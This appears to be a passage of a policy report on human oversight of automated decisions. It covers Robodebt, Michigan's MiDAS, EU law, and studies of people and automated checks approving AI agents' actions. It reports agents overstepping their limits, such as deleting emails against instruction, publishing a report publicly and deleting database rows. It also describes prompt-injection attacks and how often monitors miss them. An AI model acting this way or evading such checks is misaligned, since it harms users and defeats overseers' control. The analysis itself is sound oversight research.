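The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), in which the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had claimed.

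BTW Media points out that, besides the phase without staff, the programme had a manual phase from 2015 and later versions with more staff involvement. Some people therefore presumably received unlawful debts after an official had handled their case.

The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation.

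Tribunal members also rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. After losing an appeal, the department could cancel that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide many cases of suspected fraud on its own. An early ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, summarizes the plaintiffs' account of how it worked. The program spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks and compared the result with what the claimant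 had reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, usually to her online account. If she gave certain answers, or didn't respond within ten days, the program found that she had committed fraud. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

Fraud requires intent to deceive, which wage records can't show. The program inferred intent from a ticked box or a failure to respond, and many people didn't respond because they no longer received benefits and had stopped checking their accounts.

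In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

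In total, the agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings and promised refunds of US$20.8 million, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The often-cited 93% error rate comes from a first review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. All these percentages are shares of the accusations, not of everyone who claimed benefits. Most of the people cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

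The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates may not measure what staff contributed, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The agency's announcement doesn't explain how cases reached an investigator. The staff cases also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and people whom staff could reach may have had different histories from people who never replied. If both groups did begin with 85 false accusations in every 100, and investigators dropped no real fraud, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85, or 86%, to leave a group that was 44% wrong.

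The 44% is very high for findings that an investigator had handled, and an interim count helps explain it. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the staff cases and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding used wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The other reversals made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Investigators had mostly gone wrong by applying the same averaging rule as the program. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, because the agency reversed a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

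### What a clerk would have changed

The main fault in both systems was the averaging rule, and a clerk who applies an unlawful rule still acts unlawfully. The Michigan figures suggest that many of the false accusations would have been made even with an investigator on every case. But removing staff also exposed more people to the rule. If an investigator needs half a day for each accusation, fifty investigators can make about 500 a week, whereas a program can make that many in a minute. An agency could limit the number of people exposed just as well by capping the program's output, at least until someone had examined a sample of its results.

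The extra accusations also overwhelmed the remaining human check, appeals to a judge. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

An investigator who phones a claimant may also learn that she earned the wages in June, after her benefits had stopped. Each call like this corrects one case, and after ten the investigator might doubt the rule, but he then needs a manager who will act on his doubts. A later ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), records that the agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015 because staff told her that the program was finding fraud too often. Staff did spot the pattern, but only after almost two years. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the program's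 rules for finding fraud and that nobody had followed his advice.

Employees later in the process could do even less. The head of the unit that collected the debts testified that she had not known about the alleged error rate and could not stop collection. When callers disputed a fraud finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. These employees were human intermediaries between the program and the claimant's wages, but they provided no human check because they could not stop a wrongful collection.

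In January 2017 Michigan banned fraud findings made without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). In the *Cahoo* lawsuit against contractors and individual agency employees, the claimants alleged that staff who joined the process after August 2015 exercised no more discretion than the program had. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that a lawyer was still receiving daily calls about similar problems, even though staff review was mandatory.

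Slower decisions can also hurt claimants. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claimants were presumably entitled to the money, though the delay may have come from the surge in claims during the pandemic rather than from human review.

### The European rules

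Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, so the law requires human involvement only after the decision and only on request.

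An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every case. European regulators say in their guidance that this token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Courts can usually establish whether a reviewer had authority, but will have much more difficulty proving that she paid attention.

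The EU's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to grant or reclaim public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively during use (Article 14). The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

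These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as benefits, hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

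Article 14 might not have covered either of the systems described above, because the AI Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts without artificial intelligence, by dividing yearly incomes by 26. The Royal Commission described its automation as a rigid "system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Article 22 fits these cases better because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

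### Green's objection to oversight laws

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, reviews 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

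Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. They struggle to judge how reliable a prediction is, they defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and their overrides can introduce new biases. Requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't make people better at these tasks. Green also argued that the policies do damage because they give legal backing to the false reassurance described earlier, letting an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it.

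He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show evidence that people could perform that oversight. The public could then examine the agency's case, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

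The child-welfare screeners discussed earlier did notice wrong scores, so his finding is overstated if it means that no overseer ever catches a machine's errors. It is much more convincing as a criticism of legislators, who require human checks without asking whether anyone can perform them.

His alternative might have stopped Robodebt. A test on a few hundred old cases with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the flaw in the averaging rule before any letters went out. The department went ahead despite legal warnings, so an internal test alone might not have been enough. Requiring public approval would have made it harder for the department to go ahead, but approval would also take time, and an agency with hundreds of small programs could not put every one through a full public review.

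### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger of putting a person beside a machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

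Elish discusses the crash of Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had given them a misleading indicator.

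The claimants sued the head of Michigan's collections unit personally for directing aggressive collection of false debts. The judge dismissed the claims against her after finding that she had not authorised or knowingly accepted the policies at issue.

Some current designs seem likely to create crumple zones, where people are blamed for decisions they can't control. In Australian aged care, an assessor visits an older person and enters the details into a program, which calculates the level of support. The assessor can't override the result, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026). If the program allocates too little support, the family will probably complain to the assessor, the only person they have met. Removing the assessor would spare her the blame but leave the family with nobody to complain to. Letting her send doubtful results to someone who can change them would help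 both her and the family.

### A person who listens

Green's criticism and most of the experiments concern accuracy, but someone who loses a benefit may also want a hearing, an explanation and a remedy. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

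An official who hears appeals can be useful even if she upholds as many wrong decisions as the program made, because she can explain the result and the claimant can take her reasons to a court. This is a reason to give claimants a person they can reach, who need not be the one who approved the finding. It isn't a reason to have someone approve every decision, since an employee who approves four hundred fraud findings a day doesn't hear from claimants or explain the results to them.

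### Before the action or after it

A program can give reasons without a person acting first, provided the reasons are specific and arrive with the decision. iTnews reported that the Royal Commission recommended plain-language explanations, a clear path to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. If a letter had shown the student in the example above that the department assumed A$650 in every fortnight, she could have spotted the error at once, though she would then have needed a person who could act on her reply.

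Whether an agency must hold a hearing before it acts depends on what it is taking away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments, because a family needs that money to live on while it waits for a court to decide. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court distinguished that situation from Michigan's collection of money from people whose benefits had already ended. The four remaining claimants had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal, and the state took money from them only months or years later. The court held that the two supervisors still being sued had violated no clearly established law, but it did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

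An appeal filed before an agency acts protects someone only if the agency waits for the result. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for US$19,910 from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015, then accepted three months later that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). A program could have frozen collection as soon as his protest arrived. With this safeguard, no official has to review undisputed cases before the agency collects, and the only drawback for the state is a delay in collecting disputed debts that turn out to be real.

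But most people never appeal. Only about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings from this period went through an appeal (4,955, against 62,784 that nobody appealed). The agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody appealed. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the same lawsuit, missed his notices because they went to an online account he no longer used. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency record circumstances that could limit someone's capacity to deal with a compliance check. People who may not answer a notice are better protected by someone who tries to reach them before the debt takes effect than by a right of appeal.

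Another reason a person must review an accusation of fraud before it is made is that the finding depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which a program can't establish from wage records alone. The US Department of Labor told Michigan in 2015 that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation first, and that an automated system could not make the determination. Recovering an overpayment without alleging fraud is simpler, and a program with correct weekly earnings could calculate the amount.

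Remedies such as refunds and compensation come only after the harm, and they may come very late. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Claimants waited nearly nine years for the US$20 million settlement that followed, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Patti Jo Cahoo said she was evicted after the agency refused her new benefits because of a false fraud finding. A refund years later could not restore her home, so a check before the refusal would have helped her much more than an appeal.

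Full automation is easiest to justify when an agency is granting a benefit. In *Automated decision-making*, the law firm Hall & Wilcox considers it preferable in simple cases where someone is clearly eligible. The claimant gets her money sooner and has little reason to ask for a hearing. A wrong grant still costs public money, and it can leave her with a debt if the agency later tries to recover the overpayment. An agency could let a program approve straightforward claims and send proposed refusals to an official, as long as that official could look beyond the program's data and had time to call the claimant.

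## Tests of people approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who uses an AI agent may face as many decisions in a day as the employee with four hundred fraud findings to approve. Many agents pause before they act and show a permission prompt, which the user can allow or deny. Two studies from August 2026 measured how often people deny the requests they should deny, and compared people with an automated check on the same actions. The earlier formula can use the catch rates they measured, though the two rates for people differ widely.

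### From permission prompts to an automated check

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before doing either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so careful users would also accept most of them, and the rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading the prompts.

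By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. For many users, therefore, the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check.

In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans to have a second language model check some of the agent's actions before they take effect. Most actions skip this check. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later. The second model checks everything else, such as running commands, contacting websites and changing files outside the project.

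The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent might persuasively argue that the user had already agreed to an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted to hijack the agent (a prompt injection). When Anthropic's engineers left this material in, the check did worse on a set of real cases. They have since added some context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. A person approving the same action, by contrast, often relies on the agent's explanation.

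For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of software), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. The check is designed to block this deletion because it is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

The review has two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

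The slower review also releases some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false block usually leads to only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This doesn't help if the check allows a single dangerous action, because the user gets no prompt.

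### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code on software set up for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

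The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. It follows that the testers and the check both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
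| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the person and the check and let either one stop a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check would stop alone.

The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The testers and the check apparently tended to miss the same commands, as in the invented example with Ana. A company deciding whether to keep a reviewer behind this check should therefore use 5.2% in the earlier formula, not the overall rate of 13.6%.

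Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It also builds the check to recognise the kinds of action it considers dangerous. If it chose the test commands by the same standard, that explains some of the check's success, and the check might have done less well on commands chosen by an outside group.

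The testers were paid to try out a tool on a stranger's code, so they had little reason to care about the result. A developer who could lose her own work may read more closely. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the check did.

Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier figure of 0.4% false blocks suggests that the check blocks few harmless actions, but that figure comes from an older version of the check and from the work of Anthropic's own employees. In normal use, people reject 3% of single prompts, and some of those rejections are surely justified, so users also appear to block few harmless actions.

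### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

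Users chose their own mode, so the difference may come from the work they were doing. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will use manual approval for the most dangerous jobs. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without a prompt because a broad rule set by the user allowed them.

The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. About 6 sessions per 10,000 would then be seriously harmful with manual approval and 7 with the automated check, even though the percentage of flagged sessions that are seriously harmful is much lower with the check. The comparison is consistent with the testers' results but adds little to them.

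The 52 earlier cases also came from real work. In most of the misses among them that the engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls the check arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection only because an employee had refused the action, so at least some people were paying attention.

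Two outside firms tested the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the check more information about its surroundings. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

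Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models without it, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves. The effect of an automated check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with no check and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Neither firm tested people on the same attacks.

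Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This assumes that they would review these changes much more carefully than the testers did, which is reasonable for someone who sees one such request a week and knows what it could break, but much less so for someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

### A simulated day with an assistant

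An independent study gives a more favourable picture of people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans who did not work in the software industry and analysed data from 113 of them. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for or allowed. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

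One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a Claude model allowed the actions it judged to fit the request and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent, in seconds |
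|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| Model screens, person decides referred actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| Person writes rules beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

The time for the third group includes writing the rules. People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each.

The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, so both groups saw the same seven and could refuse them. People in the second group approved 46% of the overreach the model referred to them.

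If the model had blocked every action it referred to a person, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach. It would also have stopped three of the 11 necessary actions: moving a promotional email to the trash, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking a $35 ride to the airport for 6 a.m. People who had to review every action stopped an average of about 4.2 cases of overreach and 0.6 necessary actions. Automatic blocking would therefore have stopped about 2.8 more cases of overreach per day and 2.4 more necessary actions. It does less harm overall only if an average case of overreach is at least about 80% as bad as losing an average necessary action. Some losses might well be worse than some cases of overreach, such as a traveller missing the airport ride rather than getting an unwanted lounge pass.

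A perfect score on seven actions is also weak evidence of a high catch rate, because a check that catches only 65% of such actions would catch all seven about one time in twenty.

### What counts as overreach

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if it was harmless or the participant wanted it. The assistant's offer to call the airport and confirm the flight counted as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve or reject each action allowed it. Many of them may have thought it was a good idea. Excluding that action, this group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

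Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in various situations. In the group that wrote rules, 56 prompts about overreach involved actions that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them. Some may have sensibly reconsidered when they saw the details, but so many strict preferences are unlikely to have been mistaken.

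The rules failed mainly because people avoided firm ones. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later in the day. They approved 67% of the overreach in those prompts, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Yan can't explain the difference. Writing the rules may have reassured people that they had already dealt with the danger, since participants felt in control in all three groups. Their rules also affected which actions they were asked about, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

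Both attempts to read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing these participants needed. Only 10 of 35 chose that rule. But they didn't know in advance what would come up, and forbidding an assistant to read any private message also stops it from finding the address of a dinner.

After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference between writing rules and approving every action was statistically significant. After random assignment ended, Yan added participants to the rule-writing group because it had too few. The difference was slightly larger among the randomly assigned participants alone, so the added participants don't explain it.

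Even a firm rule depends on a program that recognises which actions it covers. Yan tested such a program on its own, using descriptions of 120 software tools chosen to include hard cases. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut the share of banned tools that could pass without review to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

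According to Yan, another independent test, AmPermBench, showed that automated permission systems missed some actions beyond the agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic similarly reported that its own check was worse at judging what a user had agreed to than at recognising danger.

### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in the other

The most obvious difference is the share of bad requests. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants often had reason to refuse. A tester for Anthropic saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. People searching images also tend to miss such rare targets.

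The number of prompts also matters, but probably explains only a little of the gap between the two studies. Yan's participants answered at most 18, too few for much fatigue to set in. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, so most of the gap was there before they had answered 50.

The wording was also very different. Yan's prompts described in plain English what would happen, including the price, recipient or data involved, as in "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". A coding agent's prompt often shows a command, and the user has to work out what it will do. Professional testers should understand commands better than most people, but they can still miss a dangerous part in the middle of a long one.

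Finally, Yan's participants had nothing else to do. They were told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and they had already answered questions about whether it should buy extras or read messages on its own. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and the prompts interrupted them. Most people who use agents at work are also trying to get something else done when a prompt appears.

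The studies don't isolate any of these explanations, because they also differed in their participants and in what they counted as a bad action. In Yan's study, screening by the model nearly halved the number of prompts and raised the share that involved overreach from 39% to 70%, but people didn't block more of the overreach. This suggests that once bad requests are common, making them more common may not help. An experiment that used one set of plainly worded requests and made 1%, 10% or 40% of them harmful would show whether rarity is the main problem.

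Anthropic's figure is the better guide for someone who approves routine commands while working on something else, although the company has an interest in the result. Yan's figure is closer to what a person might catch with a few clear requests and time to consider them, and even then about four in ten cases of overreach got through.

### Reviewing work instead of commands

A user can also let the agent finish and then inspect the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers do this as each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

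Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. A participant could find this fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but this produced evidence that exposed the fault in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. When participants missed a fault, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five about 79% of the time.

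Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but each group had only a handful of people. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference to how many faults people fixed. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This fits the earlier argument that reviewers need feedback, but the participants had also had more practice by the second round.

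An obvious failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. When a hidden fault came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is no more than suggestive. If the effect is real, it is another reason planted errors would have to be frequent.

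Better displays may help less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports a study in which participants used a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In related work by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each study had only a dozen participants, too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

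The full record of what an agent did is often too long to read. Data & Society describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Most people could have looked up the answer in less time than it would take to check how the agents got there.

The organisation's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory also shows why a correct result may not be enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. That fly was typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result, and nobody would have known from the answer alone.

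One of the laboratory's scientists had a quicker way to catch some errors in a related task. He plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Checking the plot takes seconds and draws on knowledge of flies that the agent may not have used, but the plot still looks normal if the agent shifts its labels by a single video frame.

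### Plans, limits and interruptions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of the single actions it proposes. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since people also turn down plans that are clumsy or based on a misunderstanding of what they wanted. But the difference suggests that users read plans and think about them, and pay much less attention to single actions.

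There are good reasons to expect people to review a plan better than they review individual commands. A plan is usually in ordinary language, and the user reviews it once, before the work begins, instead of reviewing a hundred commands. She also knows better than any program whether the plan matches what she wants done. In the file-clearing example, the employee might not notice the client's folder on a list of 400 files, but she could easily object to a plan to delete everything that nobody has opened for two years.

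Approving a plan can't replace a check on the actions that follow. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A sensible plan would not have included that step, because the agent came up with it only after the upload failed. The automated check blocked it. The testers added almost nothing to the check because both caught many of the same mistakes. There should be less overlap if a person judges the aim and a program checks each action, but none of these studies tested that combination. A direct test would put a harmful step into some plans and count how many people rejected the plans because of it.

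Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving each action individually. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users who approve every step have less need to interrupt because they can reject the next request.

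More interruptions could mean that these users had learned to recognise trouble, or only that they had given up another way of stopping the agent. The data don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. An interruption also comes too late for an irreversible action that takes only a second. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible. Users could therefore supervise most work loosely if something else reliably stopped the few actions that can't be undone.

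The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to CFA UK. These questions involve people when the agent is uncertain. But an agent that confidently misunderstands a request won't ask, just as a program that refers only its low-confidence cases won't refer its confident mistakes.

Developers describe a similar shift in interviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) drew on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. It identified four kinds of supervision, only one of which includes permission prompts: setting limits before the agent starts, working out a plan with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drew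 on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The practitioners said they based their decisions on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task and how well they knew the agent, and that they looked less closely under time pressure. People's accounts of their own care deserve some doubt, given how confident programmers were about the faults they had missed.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that agent developers not treat a user's repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. Otherwise, a user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may soon have to refuse a different command that does the same thing.

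Limits set beforehand avoid this problem, because they apply to every attempt and don't depend on anyone's attention. Claude Code's automated check includes some limits that a user can't waive by approving a prompt. To send secrets outside the company, for example, she has to switch the check off or run the command herself. Yan's participants rarely set firm limits when they had the choice, so a company that wants such limits may have to set them itself.

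## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded what they were allowed to do

The participants in those studies could refuse each harmful action before it happened. In most of the serious agent incidents of 2026, nobody was approving individual actions. The people who could have stopped the agents were either reading alerts or found out what had happened only afterwards.

### Two deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she confirmed. It started deleting anyway. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on. She later explained that her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the earlier conversation to save space and dropped her instruction to wait.

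Yue stopped the agent herself, which she could do only because she was watching. Her check on the agent was an instruction, and it depended on the agent retaining that instruction. If the email program had required her confirmation before each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

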